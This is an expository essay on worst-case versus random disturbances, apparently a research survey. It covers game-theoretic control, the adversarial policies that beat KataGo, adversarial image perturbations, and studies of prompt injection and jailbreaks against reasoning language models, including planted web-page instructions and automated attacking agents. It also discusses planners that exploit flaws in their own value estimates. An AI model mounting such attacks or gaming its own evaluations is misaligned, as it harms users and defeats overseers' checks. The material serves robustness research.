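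Gathering evidence about an opponent can be risky. In poker, a player sees the opponent's cards only if neither folds, so learning may require calling bets that an equilibrium strategy would fold to. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) keeps the worst-case payoff of even these exploratory strategies above a fixed floor.

Other programs learn to exploit opponents without computing such a limit. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak opponents. The agent beat weak opponents unlike those in its training, and did no worse against equilibrium opponents. But a player can do well against equilibrium opponents and still be easy to exploit. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads breaks even on average against an opponent who flips a fair coin, but loses every round to one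 who notices the pattern.

### Agents with goals of their own

Poker is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. But a neighbour with a heater, a rival company or another AI system usually has goals that partly overlap and partly conflict with the controller's. The accurate model is then a game in which each player has its own cost function. The counterpart of a saddle point in such a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can lower its own cost by changing only its own strategy.

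Limebeer, Anderson and Hendel (1994), in *A Nash Game Approach to Mixed H2/H∞ Control*, used this framework to combine the average-case and worst-case criteria. Their controller minimizes its own cost, the integral of x² + u² in the thermostat example. The disturbance minimizes the integral of

γ²w² − x² − u²

which is the score of the H-infinity game with its sign reversed. The disturbance player is the same as before, but the controller no longer counts the opponent's spending as a gain.

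If the equilibrium strategies are u = −bx and w = (a/γ²)x, the general equations in Mylvaganam and Astolfi, in *A Nash Game Approach to Mixed H2/H∞ Control for Input-Affine Nonlinear Systems*, reduce to

1 + b² − 2a(1 + b) + a²/γ² = 0

1 − 2b − b² + 2ab/γ² = 0

Each player's equation contains the other's gain, so they have to be solved together. At γ = 1 the solution is b = 0.62 and a = 0.51, whereas the zero-sum game gives 0.5 for both. In the zero-sum game, a room that is further off target makes the opponent use more energy, which counts in the controller's favour, so the controller corrects less. Here it lacks that incentive and corrects harder. The worst-case gain falls from 0.745 to 0.726, and the average cost under white noise rises from 0.417 to 0.428. Mylvaganam and Astolfi show that the controller still keeps the worst-case gain below γ, because the disturbance player still tries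 to push it above that limit.

The same kind of calculation can describe an agent with other aims if its cost function is changed, but the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. Take the plant x' = x + u + w, whose state moves away from zero without control, and suppose that w comes from a second controller that also wants the state at zero. Each controller minimizes 0.75 times the squared error plus its own squared effort. A single controller would use a gain of 2.32, but two controllers have three equilibria. In one, both use a gain of 0.93. In the other two, one controller uses 1.5 and the other uses 0.5.

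In the equal-gain equilibrium, each controller's gain is below 1, which is too low to stabilize the plant alone, so if one controller fails, the state grows without limit. In each of the other two equilibria, one controller uses a larger gain than the other. If each controller is designed on the assumption that its partner will use the larger gain, both use 0.5, and an error never shrinks, even though the two have the same goal and neither has failed.

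Zero-sum games don't have this coordination problem. Johanson and colleagues note that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and that the players can choose strategies from different equilibria without harm. A player therefore needs to know only the rules, not the other's plans. In other games, a player has to know the other's aims and which equilibrium the other expects. Mylvaganam and Astolfi note that the game of unlimited length may have no solution, one or several.

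*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise in which each player assumes that the other follows its own interests with probability 1 − ε and does the most harmful thing possible with probability ε. A player with a model of the other's behaviour can use that model in place of the harmful strategy, which extends restricted Nash responses to games with many players and partly shared aims. The player chooses ε.

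### Does an AI without rivals need robustness to adversaries?

Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether the worst-case model matters for an AI system that faces no hostile agent. Sceptics accept that a public chatbot needs protection, because some users try to break its rules, and that competing AI systems would put pressure on each other. But they think that if safety measures must withstand a system's own attempts to defeat them, the system is already unsafe, and designers should fix that instead of strengthening the measures.

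A planner's search for good plans can lead it to the worst errors in its own estimates, without any malice. Suppose a planner ranks plans by an estimate of their value. For nearly all plans the estimate is right, and the values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One plan in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the estimate, so it scores 10 although its real value is 0. A planner that compares 100 random plans finds a flawed one about once in 1,000 decisions, and otherwise picks a plan worth about 2.5. A planner that compares a million plans almost always finds a flawed one and picks it, because the best sound plan scores only about 4.9. The planner that searches more therefore gets a worse result. Similarly, some Soviet factories met production targets with useless goods because the targets measured the wrong thing, even though their managers weren't trying to hurt the government.

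Sceptics answer that no capable agent plans this way. Such an agent can't examine every possible plan, so it considers the kinds that have worked before, and training gave it no reason to look for errors in its own judgement. Someone who wants a million dollars doesn't normally plan to trick himself into believing he has it. Similarly, if a program generates 10,000 pictures of faces, the one that a face detector scores highest should still be a face. Adjusting the pixels directly to raise the detector's score can produce a meaningless pattern instead.

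In terms of the example, the sceptics claim that a trained planner proposes flawed plans much less often than once in 100,000. Choosing the best of a million plans applies about 20 bits of selection, and finding a flaw that occurs once in 100,000 plans takes about 17. If only one plan in 10¹² were flawed, finding one would take about 40 bits, and a million-plan search would almost never meet one. If one plan in 100,000 is flawed, a search of 100 plans has only a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting a flaw in a single decision, but over 1,000 decisions the chance rises to 63 per cent.

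Those who worry about adversaries doubt that the rate stays low. A system in a new environment can run into flaws that didn't exist during training, and the more inventive it is, the more unfamiliar plans it will consider. They see no reason why the plans it fails to think of should be exactly the ones it would misjudge. The disagreement is partly about how future systems will be designed, since a planner that searches directly for the highest score is much more exposed to these errors than one that imitates successful plans and checks a few alternatives.

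Such a planner meets two of the four conditions for an exact worst-case model. It has full access to the estimate it is exploiting, and it gets better at finding flaws as its general ability grows. Its budget is the range of plans it can think of, which its designers may not know. Its aims aren't opposed to theirs, because it looks for the highest score, not the most harmful outcome. The worst-case model therefore overstates the harm from a typical flaw, but assuming that the planner's errors are random understates how often it will act on them.

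## Experiments on AI systems: random against searched-for disturbances

Researchers have measured how much a search for flaws matters by testing trained AI systems first on ordinary inputs and then on inputs that a search picked for the damage they do. The board game Go gives the cleanest tests because a Go opponent meets three of the four conditions for a worst-case opponent. Its aims are exactly opposed to the player's, it sees the whole board, and the rules limit its moves. Only its ability to find the most damaging move is in doubt.

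### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. KataGo, a free program, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead before each move. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

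In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker began with random moves and played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict the reply. It could query the network on any position without limit, but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

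The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20 days on one graphics processor, 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by exploiting the scoring rules. KataGo passed too early, which let the attacker end the game while its stray stones still kept KataGo's territory from counting. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

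Training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a fast home computer, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

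Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. The attacker wins by exploiting one weakness in KataGo, not through general skill at Go. A member of the team who plays Go at expert level learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

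KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. KataGo's many opponents in those years had tried to win by playing good Go.

### Repairs and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08 per cent of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

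Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was further training, in later networks from the same run that had trained on more than twice as many ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a new exploit and KataGo then trained against it. The third was a program built on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They tried this because they suspected that the flaw came from the convolutional design of most Go networks, which processes the board through small local windows. New attackers beat every version.

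| Version attacked | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on both attacks | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, continued from round nine | 65,536 | 42% |
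| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones where it would normally take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attacker used 6 per cent as much compute as KataGo.

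The repairs did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. The separately trained attacker, which used less than 5 per cent of its victim's compute, did well at 512 visits but almost never won at 4,096. The attacker from round nine, which trained for longer and used 26 per cent of the victim's compute, still won often at high visit counts. More search also helped the December 2023 network, which lost only 27 per cent of games to the ring attack at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

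A fixed attack is easy to defend against. In each of the nine rounds, KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it was training on. It then lost to attacks that used rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside, although people find all the variants about equally easy to handle. Finding the attacks used 18 times as much compute as training against them. Training on known attacks has the same fault as a best response in poker, which can do well against its target but badly against everyone else.

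In theory, an idealized form of self-play converges to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues suspect that real self-play falls short because the program plays only against a copy of itself, which misjudges rings in the same way, so neither side learns to punish the mistake. Their experiment with the transformer weakens the other explanation. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents as a possible remedy, but they did not test it.

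The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's project site announced a new, very strong large network in April 2026. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. He began the deciding game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99 per cent chance of winning, according to a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin had five hours for the game, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In ordinary play, the best human needs a large advantage to compete with the program, while a weaker player using the ring attack could give an earlier version a nine-stone head start and win.

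Such weaknesses may persist. Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can still beat the best Go programs by playing messy, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the programs nine handicap stones. The report of his remark, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), describes no test of a particular network, so it is weaker evidence than the published win rates.

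### From random noise to the worst direction

Image classifiers, the networks that assign labels to pictures, can be tested against both random noise and changes chosen by an attacker. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to a picture, often too small to see, that an attacker has chosen to make the label wrong. Attackers usually use the network's parameters to compute which changes would increase its error fastest, then apply those changes up to a size limit. Classifiers that withstand random noise of a given size often fail on nearly every picture when an attacker chooses a change of the same size.

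Geometry explains much of the difference. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is a list of D = 150,528 numbers. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the correctly labelled pictures from the mislabelled ones, and that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number causes an error 1 per cent of the time. The boundary is then 2.33σ away from the original picture. The noise has a length of about σ√D, or 388σ, because it is spread over so many directions. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary needs only 1/167 of that length. The thermostat's random kicks mostly cancelled for the same reason, while an opponent could make them all push the same way.

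*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) used the flat-boundary model to argue that a classifier that makes errors under noise will also have adversarial errors nearby. In two examples, the attack found errors at distances of 0.159 and 0.189, where the flat-boundary model predicted 0.081 and 0.246. Improving a classifier's performance under noise should therefore help against small attacks. But a successful attack gives little information about how often noise would cause an error, because the boundary can have a narrow spike towards the picture that an attacker finds easily and noise almost never hits.

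Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measures how broad the target is. The method has four steps:

1. Run an attack on a picture and record its direction v, scaled to length 1.
2. Draw a random vector from the standard Gaussian distribution and add κ times v to it.
3. Rescale the result to the size of the original attack and add it to the picture.
4. Repeat with new random vectors, 256 in the experiments, and count how often the label is wrong.

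The share of errors is the *directional perturbation risk*. At κ = 0 it is the risk under plain noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack's success rate. The attack has found a broad region of errors if they are already common at small κ, and a narrow one if they appear only at large κ.

Rossolini uses the fourth root of D, about 20 for these pictures, as a reference point. The table gives results for 2,000 pictures from ImageNet, where each colour value could change by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B is a transformer.

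| Network | Attack | Attack succeeds | Risk at the reference κ | κ at which risk reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20 small steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |
| ResNet-50 | One large step | 93% | 9.4% | 52 |
| ResNet-50 | Rossolini's noisy attack | 99% | 10.6% | 41 |
| ViT-B | 20 small steps | 99.7% | 0.9% | 379 |
| ViT-B | One large step | 65% | 4.5% | 114 |
| ViT-B | Rossolini's noisy attack | 78% | 4.5% | 83 |

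The attack with the highest success rate gives the least information about noise. Its 20 steps lead it into a narrow region, whereas the one-step attack, which researchers usually consider weak, tends to land in a broader one. Rossolini's attack is designed to reach a broad region by averaging over many noisy versions of its current direction at each step.

Even the risk at the reference point probably overstates the danger from noise. Rossolini chose that point partly because a shift of 20 is small beside the noise's total length of 388. But plain noise has a standard deviation of 1 along any fixed direction, so it essentially never lies 20 units along v. The other argument for the reference point is that the pictures most at risk there are mostly those most at risk under plain noise, though this correlation is already falling quickly at that κ. The measure is therefore better for ranking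 attacks and pictures than for estimating how often a deployed classifier will fail. With 256 draws per picture, it also can't detect failures that noise causes once in a million draws.

Attacks represent random risk best when the allowed change is large or the classifier was already unsure. Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random changes per picture and came close to the attacks' error rates only when the changes were large. At κ = 5, the network had labelled nearly all the high-risk pictures with low confidence. Confidently labelled pictures became vulnerable in large numbers only around κ = 50. An engineer worried about camera noise could therefore use low confidence as a warning, but an attacker can also make a confident classifier fail.

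Training can also target a middle ground between random and worst-case disturbances. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a classifier on a distribution of damaging perturbations instead of the single worst one for each picture. The paper shows that the training algorithm follows an entropic risk, the kind of exponential average that risk-sensitive control minimizes.

### Giving the defender more time to reason

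More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it safe. An operator can similarly let a reasoning language model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether this makes attacks less successful. The team used OpenAI's own o1-preview and o1-mini and did not train them against the attacks.

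In each test, an attacker controlled part of the model's input and tried to make the model answer wrongly or break a rule. Some tasks were arithmetic problems that came with text the model was told to ignore. Others were questions about a web page that contained planted instructions, or requests for help that the model's safety policy forbids. The researchers varied how much the model reasoned and, separately, the attacker's resources, such as the length of the inserted text or the number of attempts.

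When the correct behaviour was unambiguous, stronger attackers succeeded more often, but the success rate of an attacker with fixed resources usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. There were exceptions:

- If the policy was ambiguous, attackers could reword a request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule, and extra reasoning didn't help.
- At very low levels, a little more reasoning sometimes raised the attacker's success, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.
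- Some inputs made the model reason less than usual, which left it more exposed.
- Unusually long reasoning could be unproductive. At most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5 per cent of cases than in typical ones.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. More reasoning about doubled the number of attempts a skilled person needed, but didn't prevent them from succeeding. Each figure rests on only 20 successful attacks, which had to be effective and varied to count, so the small differences between the middle levels mean little.

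Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but makes them less robust if the attacker has access to the intermediate reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data, so models that are already robust gain the most.

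Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones against newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time, while attacks that adapted to the models' answers succeeded several per cent of the time. It also reports that robustness improved from one version to the next and then worsened.

### How often a deployed system meets such an attacker

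In all these experiments, a system's average performance was a poor guide to its worst-case performance. KataGo plays better than any human but lost to a program that amateurs could beat. ResNet-50 and ViT-B handled most noise but failed under almost every strong attack. Zaremba and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models trained with more compute were, if anything, less robust to attempts to make them break their rules.

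But the attackers had unusual advantages. The Go attacker could play a frozen victim as often as it liked, and the image attackers could read the network's internal numbers. Most deployed systems are harder to study, and many never face an attacker. Zaremba and colleagues write that adversaries are "rarely present in the self-driving case". If one input in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 3 per cent of the time, attacks cause three failures per million inputs. An engineer can reasonably ignore these if ordinary errors are far more common and each does about as much harm.

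The argument is weaker for a system that reads whatever strangers publish and can send messages or spend money, because attackers can choose its inputs and a single failure may do serious harm. Attackers can also reuse a strategy that someone else found. The original ring attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Once people understood the strategy, they used it against several more programs without any access to their networks.

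The search is also becoming easier to automate. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) had AI agents attack image classifiers that researchers had tried to protect. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced one classifier's accuracy from 93 per cent to zero. At least two other classifiers kept their accuracy of about 80 per cent against every agent with a recorded result. The agents used models from early 2025 or earlier.

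A defender who expects such a search can change what the attacker has access to. Hiding a model's reasoning denies the attacker the information that reversed the benefit in Wu and Xiang's tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an attacker that adapts to the defence in place, and finds that the strongest defences restrict which sources an agent may use for the inputs to its actions, instead of trying to recognize malicious text. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a Go program while opponents are still learning to exploit it, so that they have no fixed target to search.

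## How the disturbance model changes measured optimization power

As the ring attack showed, a single figure for how strongly KataGo steers a game towards a win depends on which opponents count. Yudkowsky's measure in bits leaves a similar question open, because it gives a number to one outcome, such as the room's temperature on one particular morning. A controller under disturbance produces a different outcome every morning, so a figure for the controller itself requires three choices:

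- a baseline, which is what would have happened without the controller
- a class of disturbances
- a rule for combining many outcomes into one figure, such as an average, a quantile or the minimum

Under unit white noise, a room's temperature has a standard deviation of 0.71 with the thermostat disconnected, and the thermostat u = −x reduces this to 0.5. With the disconnected thermostat as the baseline, we can rank outcomes by their distance from the target and score each night in bits by how unlikely the uncontrolled room was to come at least as close.

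| Rule for combining nights | Thermostat disconnected | Thermostat on |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.44 bits | 1.85 bits |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| A night worse than 95 per cent of the others | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |

The disconnected thermostat averages 1.44 bits because some nights turn out well by luck, so only the difference between the columns is due to the controller. That difference is 0.41 bits for the average and 0.19 bits for the bad night. The minimum is zero for every gain k because white noise eventually pushes the room's temperature past any given distance from the target.

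### One controller, two figures

A simpler measure removes luck from the score. Suppose a controller narrows the range of outcomes by a factor r, and baseline outcomes are spread evenly over the wider range. A baseline outcome then lands in the narrower range with probability 1/r, so the controller scores log₂ r bits.

For the loop x' = −(1 + k)x + w, a push of magnitude at most 1 can hold the state anywhere between −1/(1 + k) and 1/(1 + k). Without control the limits are −1 and 1, so control narrows the range by a factor of 1 + k and scores log₂(1 + k) bits. Under white noise, control reduces the standard deviation by a factor of only √(1 + k), so the score is half as large. The LQG controller scores 0.5 bits against the bounded push and 0.25 against white noise, while the H-infinity controller scores 1 and 0.5.

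White noise halves the figure because each kick is over before the controller can respond, not because of the averaging. If the push is random but steady, with a strength w drawn once each night from between −1 and 1, the state settles at w/(1 + k), and the average, every quantile and the minimum all shrink by the full factor of 1 + k.

Both figures grow without limit as k increases, because ranking outcomes by distance ignores control effort. The last two columns of the table instead rank outcomes by the running cost x² + u², and show how much the controller narrows the range of √(x² + u²).

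| Controller | Distance, bounded push | Distance, white noise | Cost, bounded push | Cost, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LQG, k = 0.414 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| H-infinity, k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| k = 4 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.28 | −0.88 |

When the score includes effort, the H-infinity controller is the stronger optimizer against a bounded push but has no measured optimization power against white noise. The k = 4 controller scores highest on distance, but with effort included it does worse under white noise than applying no control.

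### A ranking that reverses

Effort isn't needed to reverse a ranking if the plant can oscillate. Consider a mass that slides freely, so that x'' = u + w, and two controllers that pull it back towards zero. Controller A acts like a stiff spring with almost no friction, and controller B like a soft spring with a lot of friction:

A: x'' + 0.1x' + 100x = w

B: x'' + 2x' + 4x = w

Under unit white noise, the variance of x is 1/(2 × friction × stiffness). This is 0.05 for A and 0.0625 for B, so A holds the mass closer to its target. The worst-case gain from w to x is 1.00 for A and 0.289 for B, so B is much better against worst-case disturbances.

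| Disturbance | Distance measured | A | B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit white noise | Standard deviation | 0.224 | 0.25 | A by 0.16 bits |
| Steady push of 1 | Offset | 0.01 | 0.25 | A by 4.64 bits |
| Sine wave of size 1 at the worst frequency | Size of the swing | 1.00 | 0.289 | B by 1.79 bits |
| Any push up to 1 | Largest distance | 1.27 | 0.35 | B by 1.87 bits |

Without a controller, the mass wanders further and further from zero, so both controllers' scores grow with time. The difference between their scores in bits stays the same because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

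Controller A is weak only near its frequency of oscillation, 10 radians per unit of time. A sine wave at 9 radians moves the mass by 0.053, about a nineteenth as far as one at 10. White noise has little of its power in so narrow a band, and a test with a few arbitrary sine waves would probably miss the weakness too. An opponent who could watch the mass bounce would find it at once. The opponent would not have to be strong, because B has the smaller average squared error once the disturbance is white noise plus a sine wave of size 0.17 at each controller's worst frequency.

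### Two optimizers pulling in opposite directions

When another optimizer causes the disturbance, the choice of baseline becomes harder. Suppose two optimizers act on an object at x = 0 that stays put when nothing pushes it. Plus pulls towards +1 with strength k₁, and Minus pulls towards −1 with strength k₂:

x' = k₁(1 − x) − k₂(1 + x)

The object comes to rest at (k₁ − k₂)/(k₁ + k₂). If the strengths are equal, it ends at zero, where it started, so an observer who compares this with a world in which neither optimizer acts sees no effect.

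Plus gets a different score if the baseline is Minus acting alone. Without Plus, Minus would bring the object to −1, a distance of 2 from Plus's target. When both pull equally hard, the distance is 1, so Plus has halved it and scores 1 bit. In general, Plus scores log₂(1 + k₁/k₂).

| Strengths (k₁, k₂) | Resting point | Plus, if neither acts in the baseline | Plus, if Minus acts alone | Minus, if neither acts in the baseline | Minus, if Plus acts alone |
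|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, Minus has a negative score against the empty baseline, although it succeeded in keeping the object half a unit closer to −1 than Plus would have left it.

The baseline in which the rival acts alone can also be computed in two ways. When both strengths are 1 and the object is at rest, Minus pushes with a constant force of −1. If the baseline replays that recorded push without Plus, the object keeps drifting away. Its distance from +1 after t units of time is 1 + t, so Plus scores 3 bits after 7 units of time and 10 after 1,023. If the baseline instead runs Minus's rule, Minus stops pushing once the object reaches −1, and Plus scores 1 bit. Regret against the best fixed controller uses the replayed version, so it is hard to interpret when the disturbance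 reacts. Because Minus reacts to the object's position, running its rule gives the better baseline here, but this requires knowing the rule.

The table gives a pair of equal optimizers the same scores whether each has strength 1 or 100, but an outside disturbance distinguishes the two cases. A steady push of 1 moves the object by 0.5 with the weak pair and by 0.005 with the strong pair. To someone who knows nothing about Plus and Minus, the strong pair looks like an excellent controller with a target of zero, though neither optimizer has that target.

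### What would have happened otherwise

Alex Altair, who has tried to turn Yudkowsky's measure into a general theory, separates several quantities that people call optimization power. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* starts from *relative* optimization, the number of bits by which a system's state improves between two moments, and proposes reserving "power" for bits per unit of time. By that definition, a thermostat that holds a room at its target all night has zero power, because the room's state doesn't improve.

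Altair's *counterfactual* optimization corrects for this kind of problem by comparing a path with the system's default behaviour. It averages the bits gained over the same period from a set of starting states, then subtracts that average from the bits gained along the path. The result depends on which starting states are in the set. If the set contains only balls released in one valley, their scores average zero by construction, so rolling to the bottom does not count as optimization. If it also contains balls on flat ground, the average is lower and the balls in the valley score above zero on average, so the measure attributes optimization to the valley.

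The cap of a water bottle is a well-known hard case. *Defining optimization* notes that putting the cap on greatly reduces the number of places the water can end up, yet few people would call a bottle cap an optimizer. If the bottle holds one litre and the room 50,000, the narrowing is worth 15.6 bits, far more than any thermostat in the tables above. That figure is right if the only disturbances are tipping and shaking the bottle. If they also include driving a nail through its side, the water can escape, and the cap's worst-case score is zero. So a high score on the narrowing measure doesn't identify an optimizer unless the disturbances are varied enough to require a response.

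Altair treats robustness as a separate quantity and considers two measures of it. One is the length of the gradient, which describes how quickly the bits change as the starting state changes. The other is the whole distribution of bits when the starting state is uncertain. He prefers the distribution because people ask about robustness when they don't know what might happen.

Measured optimization power depends on which disturbance model is chosen. For small perturbations, the length of the gradient is the greatest loss an opponent can cause per unit of perturbation. As with the image classifiers, a random perturbation of the same length typically causes much less loss, here smaller by a factor of √D in a system with D dimensions. Uncertainty about the perturbations isn't enough to justify the random model, since an observer may also be uncertain whether someone is choosing them.

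Altair suggests a test case in the *Game of Life*, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some patterns, called glider guns, keep emitting small moving shapes. One could flip each cell in turn, run the grid for 1,000 steps and plot how many of these shapes are lost. Altair expects most flips to do nothing or to destroy nearly everything, but hasn't run the test. If he is right, the average loss would be misleading, because it would fall between the two groups.

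A more basic objection is that an outcome's improbability depends on who is judging. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* points out that a good enough predictor would not have been surprised when Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX succeeded. If we measured optimization by that predictor's surprise, we would find none there, although many people consider Musk a powerful optimizer.

Defenders of the measure answer that it uses the probability of the outcome in the baseline, where the agent is absent. The predictor may be sure that Musk's companies will succeed and still think that nothing like them would exist without him. More knowledge can therefore raise the score as well as lower it.

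Measuring optimization power relative to a predictor's knowledge stops working when that knowledge is complete. Suppose a predictor knows every draught in advance and can calculate that an unheated room will be exactly 3 degrees too cold at dawn. The chance that the room comes within 0.1 degrees of the target without heating is then zero, so a thermostat that achieves this scores infinitely many bits. On a night when the draughts happen to cancel, the thermostat scores zero. A finite, nonzero score requires a spread of possible disturbances, so it has meaning only relative to a class of disturbances. An engineer can avoid the question of whose uncertainty to use by stating the class and running the room with and without the thermostat.

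### Rankings and numerical values

Yudkowsky's measure needs only a ranking of outcomes, as do some ways of combining outcomes. Suppose a house at dawn has four possible outcomes, from best to worst: it is comfortable, it is cool, it is cold, or its pipes have frozen. Thermostat P leaves the house comfortable on 60 per cent of nights and cold on 40 per cent. Thermostat Q leaves it cool on 98 per cent of nights and lets the pipes freeze on 2 per cent.

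The ranking is enough to compare P and Q by their worst nights or by any quantile. P has the better worst night because cold is better than frozen. P also has the better median, but on a night that is worse than three-quarters of the others, Q is better because its house is cool and P's is cold.

An average-case figure requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. If the four outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0 and −100, P averages 6 and Q averages 5.84. If frozen pipes are worth −50 instead, Q averages 6.84 and has the higher average, even though the order of preference is the same. A worst-case guarantee depends only on that order, so it can be stated for a system whose goals are known only as a ranking.

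Converting outcomes to bits gives numbers that depend on the baseline. The table shows the scores of the same two thermostats against two baselines, a house with no heating and the same house with its old heater.

| Outcome | Probability, no heating | Bits | Probability, old heater | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 1/32 | 5 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Cool | 1/32 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Cold | 7/16 | 1 | 7/16 | 0.09 |
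| Pipes freeze | 1/2 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 |
| **Average for P** | | 3.40 | | 1.24 |
| **Average for Q** | | 3.92 | | 0.98 |

Q is the stronger optimizer against one baseline and P is stronger against the other, even though the thermostats themselves are the same. Frozen pipes score zero under both baselines, however expensive the repair.

One could try to include the values by measuring how much of the baseline's expected value, rather than its probability, lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Value is counted from the worst outcome. With values of 10, 8, 0 and −50 and no heating in the baseline, a comfortable house scores 3.77 bits instead of 5. But the score depends on the worst outcome on the list, even if it never happens. Adding a fire worth −1,000, with probability zero, raises the score to 4.95. As the fire's value falls further, the score approaches 5, the same as when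 the values are ignored.

### Averages over all environments

Researchers who want to measure the intelligence of machines face the same choices on a larger scale, with whole environments in place of disturbances. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Their formula is

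Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

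Some such weighting is unavoidable. Suppose the environments are all the sequences of n coin tosses, the agent has to predict each toss, and every sequence counts equally. Then every way of predicting gets n/2 tosses right on average, because earlier tosses carry no information about later ones, just as with white noise. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves a no-free-lunch theorem of this kind for a version of the measure with finite environments.

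He also shows that Legg and Hutter's measure is biased unless one restricts the programming language used to define K. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a constant to K, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. But even a 20-bit constant can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

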